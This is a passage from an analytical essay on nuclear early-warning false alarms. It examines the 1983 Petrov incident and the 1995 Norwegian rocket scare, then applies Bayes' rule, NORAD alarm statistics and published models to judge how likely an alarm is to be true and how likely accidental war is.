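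The claim that other sensors showed nothing is the weakest of the four reasons, at least for the first few minutes. Russia Matters and Chatham House both list the lack of radar data among Petrov's grounds. But Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so they could not have detected an ICBM until about halfway through its flight. Petrov said he made his decision in under five minutes, when the radar screens would have been empty even in a real attack. The lack of radar data therefore could not have justified his first report, though it could have reassured him later.

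The Soviet Union had another type of radar that might have helped sooner. Over-the-horizon radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can detect launches thousands of kilometres away. One in the Soviet Far East joined the warning system in July 1983, but Votintsev wrote that it could detect American launches reliably only in favourable conditions. None of the witnesses mentions Petrov consulting it.

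The operators' picture was therefore the only evidence available in those minutes that could have shown whether the five missiles were real, and it depended on a clear view.

### How Petrov's account changed

In interviews over nearly two decades, Petrov gave widely varying accounts of how sure he had been. In 1999 he told the Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut". Later in life he put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He described a much more confident decision to the Russian news agency TASS, saying that he had called his superiors two minutes later and told them the computer had failed.

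Petrov could have had a gut feeling that the alarm was false and still thought the odds were even, since he had to report something whether or not he felt sure. But if he did think the odds were even, then by reporting a false alarm he gave his superiors a much firmer judgment than he held. He was right, but they could not have known how uncertain he was.

PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Moscow research organisation, lists other changes. Most importantly, Petrov said in some interviews that he was helped in his decision by the operators watching the satellite picture, who had not seen any launches, but in others he said he was forbidden to use their information. He also described a "red button" at the command post that was not connected to anything. Vasily Lata, a retired general, told PIR Center that no such button ever existed.

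The story about the button has no bearing on the decision. The contradiction about the operators matters more, because their picture was Petrov's best evidence. Podvig accepts that the lack of visual confirmation contributed to the decision. Petrov's commanding officer, Nikolai Sobinov, gives this some support, as he recalled that Petrov considered his crew's reports before calling the alarm false.

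Sobinov told Votintsev that night that Petrov and his crew had followed their instructions, which contradicts the popular idea that Petrov broke the rules. PIR Center argues that the duty officer's job was only to report the alarm, while the main warning centre was responsible for analysing it. Forden and colleagues, however, describe Petrov's centre as responsible for validating the satellites' warnings. Petrov's report would fit either version of the rules, because he passed on the alarm and added his opinion to it.

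Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat. Gavrilin partly supports this in his memoir, where he recalls that the designers' representatives tried to blame the crew, while Votintsev and his officers tried to blame the designers and the procurement side. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him over paperwork. In 2004, Petrov explained the lack of an official reward by saying that "someone would have had to take the rap" for the system's failure.

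### Whether he saved the world

Petrov prevented a nuclear war only if, without his report that the alarm was false, his superiors would have believed it and launched missiles before any American warhead exploded. Both assumptions are open to question.

The witnesses disagree about whether the alarm ever left the satellite centre.

| Witness | Role in 1983 | Where the alarm went |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov, in the Washington Post | Duty officer | Automatically to the General Staff |
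| Sobinov | Commander of Petrov's unit, who arrived after Petrov had reported | To the early-warning command post, followed by Petrov's report that it was false |
| Votintsev | Commander of the missile-defence and space-defence forces | Nowhere, because Petrov did not let it out |
| Gavrilin | Member of the inquiry | No further than the warning system itself |

Sobinov's version is the most convincing of these. He came to the command post that night and had to account to Votintsev for what had happened. Votintsev dates the alarm to July and describes a mass launch, so his memory of the details seems poor. Elsewhere in the collection compiled by Pozdeev, he writes that the system sent its warnings to the leadership's command posts automatically, so Petrov could not have withheld them. Podvig thinks the alarm probably went through the whole chain of command to the General Staff, in which case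 Petrov could only advise his superiors.

His advice may still have mattered. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's account that the General Staff was calling him for more information, which suggests it wanted a human opinion before it acted. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who thought Soviet forces relied on launch on warning, believed Petrov's background was crucial because he had not been trained to respond "by checking boxes and accepting computers' assessments as final". Another officer might have confirmed the alarm, and a confirmation backed by the computer's highest reliability rating would have been harder to dismiss.

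Podvig replies that several levels of command stood above Petrov and that one of them would probably have recognised the error. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and officers knew that the system was unreliable. He also describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. All but one recognised the order as a mistake. This shows that Soviet officers could be sceptical of machine-generated messages, but one division still followed the order. In 1983 the officers above Petrov had less of the raw data than he did, so if he had confirmed the alarm, they might have had to wait for the radars.

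Blair and Podvig disagree most about the last premise, that the leadership would have launched on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* supports Blair. It describes the Soviet command system as based on launch on warning until the country broke up, and it says the General Staff could start a missile attack without political approval. If both points are correct, a confirmed alarm would have gone to commanders who were prepared to fire within minutes, at a time when the leadership already feared a surprise attack. Votintsev also took the danger seriously, writing that it was easy to imagine what decision the country's leaders might have faced.

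Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He says Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions, so the most they would have done in response to the alarm was send the preliminary command. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered even that. Lata goes further, saying Oko was still on trial and not yet connected to the command system. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oko's formal acceptance nine months earlier, or with an inquiry that reported to the defence minister.

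Podvig's case is stronger, partly because it does not depend entirely on his reading of Soviet doctrine. Five missiles threatened only a small part of the Soviet forces, so even a government prepared to launch on warning would have had little reason to do so. But his earlier work leaves some room for doubt. In 2002 he wrote that the integrated warning system planned around 1972 was meant to make launch on warning possible, whereas in 2025 he wrote that the system built at that time was not aimed at enabling it. Soviet planners may have wanted the option without intending to rely on it, and nobody can be sure whether frightened leaders would have used it.

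Petrov's report most likely shortened an alarm that would have ended without war. He could not have known that, since he did not know what his superiors would believe or do. He gave them the correct answer while it could still influence them. In 2004 he said that foreigners "tend to exaggerate my heroism" and that he had simply been in the right place at the right moment.

The records that could settle the matter are not public. The General Staff's log would show whether the alarm arrived, how long officers there took it seriously and whether they told the defence minister or the general secretary, Yuri Andropov. The inquiry's report would show what the software did wrong, and the duty officer's instructions would show how much discretion Petrov had. Historians depend instead on memoirs and interviews from years later, and the people who gave these accounts disagree even about who led the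 inquiry. Votintsev names Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff, while Gavrilin names Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy defence minister.

### The three times

| Interval | Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|
| Time to doubt | Probably within the first few minutes, but no published record gives the moment |
| Time to judgment | Two minutes in one of Petrov's interviews and under five in another; unknown for the General Staff |
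| Time to cause | About three days to agree on a lighting error; the role of the clouds remains a reconstruction |

The figures for how long Petrov took to reach his judgment come from him alone. The two-minute figure fits Podvig's account only if Petrov was counting from one of the later alarms, since a few minutes passed between the first reported launch and the rest. The often-quoted ten minutes, which Russia Matters gives, is an estimate of how much time he had rather than how long he took.

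The figure of three days comes from Gavrilin. Because the satellite was still in orbit, the investigators had little to work with except the data it transmitted, and they had to find the cause largely by argument. Gavrilin recalled that Votintsev hardly let them sleep and accepted the explanation about light and shadow only with great difficulty.

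## A real rocket that might have been an attack: Norway, 25 January 1995

At about 06:24 UTC on 25 January 1995, a large research rocket took off from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. The alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 and at Serpukhov-15 in 1983 had involved no missiles, but this rocket was real, so an equipment check would only have confirmed that the radar was working. The difficulty was interpreting what it had detected. The Soviet missiles of March 1980 had also been real, but American officers only had to find out where they would land. In 1995 that might not have been enough, because one kind of attack would begin with a missile exploding high above the Earth.

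### What the radar could see

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights for a joint Norwegian and American project. Nine days after the launch, Higgins reported in The Independent (*How Boris saved the Kremlin*) that it was 21 metres long, weighed about six tons and flew for 23 minutes before falling into the sea off Spitsbergen. Podvig puts its highest point at about 1,500 km. David Hoffman of the Washington Post, whose report appears in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998), counted 607 Norwegian research rockets since 1962, all of them smaller.

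The rocket flew towards the North Pole, passing through the view of the radar near Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola Peninsula. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of the Trident, the missile carried by American submarines, and found that the two flights matched closely where they were high enough for the radar to detect.

| What rose above the radar's horizon | What it resembled in a Trident's flight |
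|---|---|
| The third stage, burnt out and coasting behind the rest | The discarded first stage |
| The fourth stage, with the instruments | The missile while its second stage was burning |
| The nose cone coming off | The nose cone coming off at a similar height and speed |

The first two stages had dropped away too low for the radar to detect, so the crew could not tell that the rocket had started with four stages.

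Forden and colleagues think the radar's computers almost certainly would have raised an alarm at this pattern. They inferred this from the rocket's known flight, without Russian radar records. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, lent this some support shortly afterwards when he said that civilian and nuclear missiles look "practically the same" early in flight. He also said the rocket could have flown 3,500 km on the best trajectory, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, but his estimate of the range is plausible. A rocket that reaches a height *h* when fired almost straight up can travel roughly 2*h* when fired at the most efficient angle. For this rocket, that is about 3,000 km, enough to reach Moscow if it had been aimed there.

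### Why one missile could look like the start of an attack

The rocket's resemblance to a Trident does not fully explain the alarm, because the rocket was heading away from Russia. Forden and colleagues point out that it crossed the path that American ICBMs would take from their main fields to Moscow. A nuclear explosion at that height would disturb the upper atmosphere and could temporarily blind Russian radars to the missiles that followed. Petrov had doubted his alarm partly because he expected an attack to be massive, but in this scenario a massive attack would start with one missile.

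It is less certain that Russian officers had this scenario in mind that morning. Two Russian military newspapers describe the blinding attack in accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), but both articles date from 2014 and their wording is nearly identical, so they probably share a source. Hoffman reports that Western officials suggested the Russians had a related fear, that the explosion's electromagnetic pulse would disable their command system. The Russians he quotes worried simply that the missile might hit Russia. Sokolov mentioned Moscow, and Nikolai Devyanin, who designed the president's nuclear briefcase, said the missile could have reached the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes.

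If the rocket was a blinding attack, other missiles had to be on their way. Russia's warning satellites were watching the American ICBM fields, and Forden and colleagues conclude that Russian leaders had reliable information that no ICBMs were coming. They had no such information about submarine-launched missiles. A Trident from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the first radar detection, and one from the Pacific could have arrived without warning.

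*How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today*, a 2015 opinion article in Common Dreams, goes further, claiming that Russia had no working radars able to detect Tridents from either ocean and so had "no way to know" whether it was under attack. That seems overstated for January 1995. According to Hoffman, two older radars in Latvia still helped to cover the north-west, under an agreement that ran until August 1998.

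### The notice that went missing

On 21 December 1994, Norway's Foreign Ministry sent a letter to the embassies in Oslo announcing the launch of three research rockets between 15 January and 10 February. The letter named the Black Brant XII, described it as a four-stage rocket and listed the areas where the stages would fall. Higgins adds that Norway also posted a notice on the international network for air traffic and broadcast the time and place to shipping on the day of the launch. A Russian scientist was visiting the range when the rocket went up.

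Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the radar crew, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the notice. The Russian arms control expert Alexander Pikayev told the American television series Frontline, in *Alexander Pikayev*, that the notice was lost between the foreign and defence ministries or inside the Defence Ministry. Nobody has published a record that shows which. Norway had written in its letter that no reply was necessary, so it had no way of noticing the failure.

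The notice may also have arrived but not helped. An official could easily have filed it as routine after some 600 uneventful launches. It omitted the rocket's weight and maximum height, and the fact that the rocket was the largest yet launched from Andøya. A radar crew that had read the notice would have expected a rocket, but not necessarily one that resembled a Trident.

### How far the alarm went

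By Devyanin's account in Hoffman's report, the radar operators were under great pressure. Nobody wanted to miss another intruder after 1987, when a young German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. But the operators could also expect a reprimand for a false alarm. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and the general on duty passed the alert on rather than risk being blamed for a disaster.

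The operators reported accurately and claimed no more than the radar could show. But this left people further from the data to decide what the missile was. Each officer also had more to fear from withholding a real warning than from forwarding a false one, so officers could pass the alarm up the chain even if none of them believed it.

The public first heard of the launch that afternoon, when the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot down a rocket. Podvig notes that Russia had no missile defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour, but by then the dollar had jumped and a Norwegian bank had called the director of the rocket range to ask whether he was responsible. The Oslo Nuclear Project, a University of Oslo group that has worked through Norwegian archives, writes that the report shocked the Norwegian authorities.

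### Yeltsin's briefcase

On 26 January, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said in Lipetsk that the rocket had made him turn to his nuclear briefcase for the first time. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Russia Matters, he said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and his generals and followed the rocket "from beginning to end". If he was right, the alarm had reached the only people who could send the preliminary command that readied the launch system.

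Many accounts accept his statement. Devyanin said that the alert went off on all three briefcases and that Yeltsin spoke by telephone with the other two holders, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". In a Frontline interview in the late 1990s, Bruce Blair also described an emergency conference with Yeltsin, though he introduced parts of the story with "I believe". Pikayev accepted that Yeltsin opened the briefcase, but only to receive information.

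These accounts may not be independent of one another. All of them appeared after Yeltsin's public claim, and some of their detail could come from knowing how the system was supposed to work. Devyanin knew exactly what an alarm should have triggered, but Hoffman does not say he was at a command post that morning.

Podvig's evidence against the claim comes partly from an oral history workshop that the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas held in London for the twentieth anniversary. Stanford FSI's *The closest we came to nuclear war* (2016), the announcement of a talk by Pelopidas, describes the workshop as the first meeting of Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the event. It also describes two conflicting ways that people remember the incident, one alarmist and one untroubled. Podvig cites the workshop report for his statement that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the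 matter had confirmed the use of the briefcases on 25 January. He also cites a 2014 message from Blair, who had been one of the best-known supporters of the original story, as evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

Podvig has also changed his mind. Ten years after the event, he wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it had probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin.

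Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. His army was fighting a difficult war in Chechnya, and *Yeltsin goes to the provinces for reassurance* (Higgins, 1995) reports that he complained on the same trip that the media kept calling the army weak. Within two days, the Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. Officers in the warning forces also had a motive to exaggerate. The newspaper Izvestia reported in 1997 that they were resisting a plan to put missile defence under the Strategic Missile Forces, and the rocket let them show how useful they were.

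Yeltsin also boasted to reporters that "not a minute passed" before the military knew the rocket's speed, path and landing point, which fits badly with a crisis. If that was true, he had no dangerous decision to make, and if he was exaggerating, his claim about the briefcase is less credible too. On the present evidence, the alarm probably reached a command centre in Moscow, but the emergency conference with Yeltsin probably did not happen. The Russian government has never released the records that could confirm this.

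### How close Russia came to a launch

According to Frontline's *A Close Call*, Russian commanders waited four minutes for a launch order, until the objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. That timing is hard to reconcile with a 23-minute flight. The instruments would have been near the top of their climb by then, and only a discarded lower stage could have come down so early. The US European Command repeats the dramatic version on a history page, writing that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack".

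Some evidence suggests that Russian forces reacted. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that they had gone on "some sort of" alert, though not a full one. Blair said that the strategic forces received orders to increase their readiness, but that mobile missiles did not leave their garages and bomber crews did not load warheads. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat who accepted the briefcase story, had heard that the alert never reached the launch crews. No account describes Russian leaders sending the preliminary command.

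Blair still thought there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch. By his account, Russian command posts had ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide, and confusion may have lasted eight of them. Vladimir Dvorkin, who then ran a Defence Ministry research institute, told Hoffman that there had been no danger at all, because no leader would launch over one missile. Podvig agrees that the system was not designed to respond to a single missile, and he rated the danger three out of ten. Even Pikayev, who thought launch on warning was unavoidable for Russia, ruled out a launch in this case. He did think that several missiles heading for Russia could have led to a mistake.

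The sceptics have the better case for January 1995. Blair's warning is more convincing for a similar launch during a confrontation with the United States, when officers might interpret the same radar track as the start of an attack they already expected.

### What more time would have done, and what better information would have done

The rocket's last motor stopped 93 seconds after launch, according to Hoffman. The rocket then coasted, and the radar could calculate its landing point more accurately each minute. An officer at the warning station told Izvestia that the path led towards Spitsbergen and "required no extraordinary actions". A few minutes were therefore enough to dispel the fear of a strike on Moscow or the Kola Peninsula.

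More time would have helped less in the blinding scenario, where the rocket's landing point does not matter. The officers could only have waited to see whether it exploded. This may be why they reportedly tracked it for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, though Forden and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of information about Tridents. In a real attack, missiles from the Atlantic could have reached Moscow before that wait ended.

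The radar crew could have assessed the rocket much faster with a notice in hand. They could have compared its track with the announced launch site and direction, and it would have become less alarming each minute it stayed on the announced path. An attacker could send a false notice, but would then have to fire a missile that matched it. The crew needed the planned trajectory and a call on the morning of the launch to make this check, and the December letter provided neither.

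Common Dreams points out that satellites over the oceans would have shown that no Tridents were rising from the North Atlantic or the Gulf of Alaska, though they could not have identified the rocket itself. A blinding attack would have made no sense without missiles to follow it.

### Notices and shared warning data since 1995

Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig. When it launched another research rocket in January 1999, it again told Russia beforehand. A Russian military spokesman announced on the day of the launch that the warning system had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*.

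Russia also issues warnings to aircraft about its own missile launches off Norway. *Military Muscle-Flexing as Interstate Communication* (Åtland, Nilsen and Pedersen, 2022) examines the warnings from 2015 to 2021 and treats them partly as political signals. Russia can thus use a safety notice both to keep pilots out of an area and to remind a neighbour of its missiles.

Under the main formal arrangement between Washington and Moscow, a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The agreement did not cover the Black Brant, a research rocket launched from a third country. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement that both countries joined, covers ballistic missiles and satellite launchers but does not clearly cover research rockets that never reach orbit. Warning of those launches still comes mainly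 through diplomatic letters and notices to aircraft and shipping.

In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, but said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. That agreement is separate, so it did not end when New START expired in February 2026. Governments do not routinely publish these notices, so outsiders can't easily check whether every launch in 2026 has had one.

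Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum for a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work together. The centre never opened, largely because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

In 1995 an American officer at such a centre could have identified the NASA rocket and reported that American satellites saw no other launches. But the Russians would have had to trust the country they suspected of attacking them. Common Dreams proposed instead giving Russia access to Western sensor technology so that it could check for itself. Either remedy might make a government readier to launch on a warning, because it would trust its warnings more. A notice that reaches the radar crew carries much less of that risk.

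### The three times

| Interval | Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 |
|---|---|
| Time to doubt | Unknown; the officers quoted in Izvestia said only that they sorted it out quickly |
| Time to judgment | Not officially known; roughly 10 minutes of tracking by Forden and colleagues' account, up to 8 minutes of confusion by Blair's |
| Time to cause | Probably within hours, since the rocket range was explaining the launch to callers the same day |

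The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote in 2020 that, according to people present, the crisis lasted about half an hour. The rocket's flight was shorter than that, so the figure may include the time it took to stand down. None of the published figures comes with a log or a stated starting point, so each could be counted from the launch, the radar's first detection or the alert's arrival in Moscow.

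## How likely an alarm is to be true

A warning system can detect almost every attack and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if attacks are much rarer than false alarms. How much to believe an alarm therefore depends on both the sensors and the base rate, meaning how often real attacks and false alarms occur in general.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how American nuclear forces should treat signals from their sensors, defines probability as a degree of belief. By this definition, an officer can put the chance of an attack at 10% even though nobody has ever observed one.

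### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change a belief. In words, the odds of an attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is in an attack than without one. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(attack | evidence) / P(no attack | evidence) = [P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)] × [P(attack) / P(no attack)]

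The fraction in the first pair of square brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence raises the probability of an attack if this ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is 1.

Petrov's argument about the five missiles fits this form. If 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms show so few, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.5, or 0.04, so the low count divides the odds of an attack by 25. The 1-in-50 and one-half figures are invented, and the strength of his argument depended on how accurate his own estimates were.

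### How many alarms NORAD handled

Hart and Goldwater published counts for the 18 months up to the end of June 1980.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The four threat assessment conferences concerned the Mount Hebo radar track, the test scenario of November 1979, the Kuril launches and the faulty circuit of June 1980. None involved an attack, so false alarms at this middle level occurred about 2.7 times a year.

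*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. NORAD held two threat assessment conferences a year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the other four years, an average of 0.9 a year. Over the same seven years, display conferences on possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening the conferences. She adds that NORAD's commander had become less likely to escalate if the sensor site reported nothing. The counts therefore reflect changes in procedure as well as the number of false signals.

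Nobody has published similar counts for the Soviet Union. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but these do not show how often ordinary alarms occurred.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack is 0.1% a year, any attack would trigger a middle-level alarm, and false alarms at that level continue at 2.7 a year. Over 1,000 years there would be one real alarm and about 2,700 false ones, so about one alarm in 2,700 would be real.

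Now assume a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack within the week is 1%. In 10,000 such weeks there would be 100 real alarms and about 510 false ones. An alarm would be real about 16% of the time, although the sensors would be no better than before.

Next, the officers check an independent, working sensor that would detect 95% of attacks, and it shows nothing. In the 10,000 crisis weeks, the sensor would show nothing in 5 of the 100 real attacks and in practically all of the 510 false alarms, so the chance that the alarm is real falls to 5 in 515, or about 1%. The 95% has to apply at the moment of the check. A northern radar cannot detect an ICBM six minutes after launch, so its silence at that point has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 16%.

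A second screen fed by the same computer doesn't help either. If the computer causes the false alarms, the second screen shows missiles in all 510 of them as well as in all 100 real attacks, so the chance that an attack is real is still 16%. The direct lines from the sensors to SAC were somewhat more useful. Two of the four middle-level alarms began inside NORAD's equipment, and a direct line could reveal that kind of error. In the other two, the sensors had detected real objects, so a second display of the same sensor's data would have shown the same thing. Based on only these four alarms, a match between NORAD's display and a direct one would double the odds of an attack.

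Agreement from an independent sensor would be much stronger evidence, because two unrelated false alarms rarely coincide. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year and calculated the chance of another within 27 minutes, which is an ICBM's flight time minus three minutes to launch a response. That chance is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. If this is the chance that the second sensor wrongly agrees with the first, its agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by more than 18,000.

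| Assumed chance of attack | Alarm alone is real | Independent sensor is silent | Independent sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 530,000 | 41% |
| 0.1% a year | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 53,000 | 87% |
| 1% a year | 1 in 270 | 1 in 5,300 | 99% |
| 1% in one week | 16% | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The percentages in the last column are much lower if the sensors can fail together. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of slides on nuclear command systems, summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary. Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing. If a shared fault makes the second sensor agree with one false alarm in 1,000, the table's 87% for an attack probability of 0.1% a year drops to 26%.

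### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. If officers change only how much evidence they demand, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose two independent sensors each detect 95% of attacks. If officers respond when either one reports missiles, they miss 0.25% of attacks but respond to every false alarm from either sensor. If they wait for both to agree, they avoid nearly all the false alarms but miss almost 10% of attacks. Marsh argues that reducing one error always increases the other, but a better sensor, or a third independent one, can reduce both.

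In a crisis, the American rules made NORAD more likely to accept a false alarm. Bruce Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in a warning. Intelligence of high tension plus one false sensor report could therefore produce a high-confidence warning.

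In the worked example, that combination indicates a real attack only 16% of the time. Tension is a good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but NORAD's rule gave it far too much weight by treating it as equal to a second sensor. Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Sabotage is possible, but sensors also break down for ordinary reasons during crises.

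### How sure is sure enough

The earlier threshold for acting, written as odds, is *p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*, where *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *B* is the benefit of acting if it is real, and *C* is the harm from acting if it is not.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, combine this with Bayes' rule. The result is a test that officers could apply to the evidence itself:

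likelihood ratio > (*C* / *B*) × (odds against an attack beforehand)

In the earlier illustration, *C* / *B* was 1 to 10,000 for starting bomber engines and 99 to 1 for launching missiles. At those ratios, a peacetime alarm with a 1 in 2,700 chance of being real justifies starting engines. If a working independent sensor detects nothing, the chance drops to 1 in 53,000 and the crews can stay in their quarters. In the crisis week, they should start the engines even if the second sensor detects nothing, because the chance is still 1%, about 100 times the threshold.

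This supports SAC's decisions after June 1980 to compare sources before alerting its crews and to require this only "under most conditions". An alarm from one source fails the test for launching in every row of the table. At 0.1% a year, even agreement between two independent sensors falls short of 99%.

The test leaves out a third choice, to wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst who must either warn a leader now or wait until the situation is clearer. Waiting makes sense when the next evidence could change the decision and will arrive before the decision window closes. Radar data on an ICBM meet both conditions, since they arrive about 17 minutes before the last moment to order a launch. Data on a missile from a nearby submarine may arrive too late.

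### When the probability of attack is a guess

Nobody knows whether the chance of attack is 0.1% a year or something quite different. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* finds that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and run from zero to certainty. Standley and colleagues used wars between states from 1816 to 2007 to estimate an 8.8% yearly chance that a NATO country would be attacked. At that rate, one middle-level alarm in 31 would be real, but the estimate counts conventional wars, and a nuclear attack is surely much rarer.

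Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. If an attack were certain to come during the week, we would expect one real alarm and 0.05 false ones, so an alarm would be real about 95% of the time. This is still below the 99% assumed for launching, so no estimate of the base rate would justify launching on such an alarm alone. Starting engines is justified if the chance of attack is above about 0.03% a year. The base rate estimate matters more for actions less serious than launching but more serious than starting engines, such as moving the president to an aircraft.

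The rest of the calculation is easier to check. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests that narrow questions, such as how often a detector gives false readings, may be easier to analyze than the overall risk of nuclear war. Engineers can use frequent missile tests to study a satellite's misses and false reports, but not how it would perform in a mass attack, when an enemy might try to blind it.

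An officer who is certain that a surprise attack cannot happen will dismiss a real one no matter how many sensors report it, because a base rate of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that Americans have moved too far toward this certainty because they presume that war would build up slowly. It says this presumption has made training complacent and recommends preparing operators for a real surprise attack.

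### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore a real one

In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, NORAD held 147 display conferences on possible threats, or about two a week, and none was prompted by an actual attack. An officer would have been right to conclude that such warnings are nearly always false, but it would be dangerous if he then stopped checking them.

Even a modest loss of attention can cancel out an improvement in the sensors. Suppose engineers raise a system's detection rate from 95% to 99% by making it more sensitive, but the extra false alarms lead officers to dismiss one warning in ten without checking it. The officers and the system together now catch only 89% of attacks, down from 95%. False alarms therefore matter even to a designer who cares only about missed attacks.

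The June 1980 alarms offer a limited test of whether this happened. According to the Department of Defense, duty officers were aware "from the beginning" that both alarms were probably false. SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft on 6 June, three days after the same equipment had produced a false alarm. But SAC's rules called for an alert on any indication of attack, even one that nobody believed, so this shows only that the officers followed the rule, not that they still took the warnings seriously.

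The stricter rule that followed depended more on judgment, but it also spared the crews some needless alerts that could have taught them to distrust a real one. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a summary of testimony given five years later, says that NORAD had addressed the faults behind the earlier events but that false events had not stopped. No real attack has followed a run of false alarms, so the record cannot show how often people would have missed a real warning.

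### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have used the NORAD counts to estimate the risk that a false alarm will start a war. Their estimates differ enormously, mainly because they disagree about what happens after an alarm.

Marsh compares two policies. Under what she calls launch-on-warning, the president may fire when one type of sensor reports an attack, while launch-under-attack requires two types to agree. She counts six false alarms in six years. If the president retaliated every time, launch-on-warning could lead to an accidental war after one year on average. Under launch-under-attack, an accidental war would require two false alarms to overlap, which she expects about once in 19,500 years.

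The second figure depends almost entirely on her assumption that the sensors fail independently. If one false alarm in 1,000 appeared on both types of sensor because of a shared fault, the wait would be at most about 1,000 years. Her comparison is good evidence for requiring two sensors, but it doesn't show that the system is safe for millennia.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) assume that both superpowers would adopt launch-on-warning in a serious crisis. They conclude that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They do not estimate how likely such a crisis is.

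In such models, the risk depends on whether officers can resolve an alarm before the time to launch runs out. If an alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that it remains unresolved is e^(−*w*/*y*) under a common assumption. With *y* at 3.5 minutes and *w* at 12, that chance is about 3%. But at NORAD's 1983 rate, there would be about 21 display conferences on possible threats in a 30-day crisis, and the chance that at least one remained unresolved would be about 50%. These inputs are illustrative and are not the ones Wallace and colleagues used, but they show how a small risk per alarm adds up.

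Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting display conferences as false alarms and for making retaliation automatic when time ran out. The events of 3 June 1980 support her objection to automatic retaliation, because the officers rejected the data well before the conferences ended.

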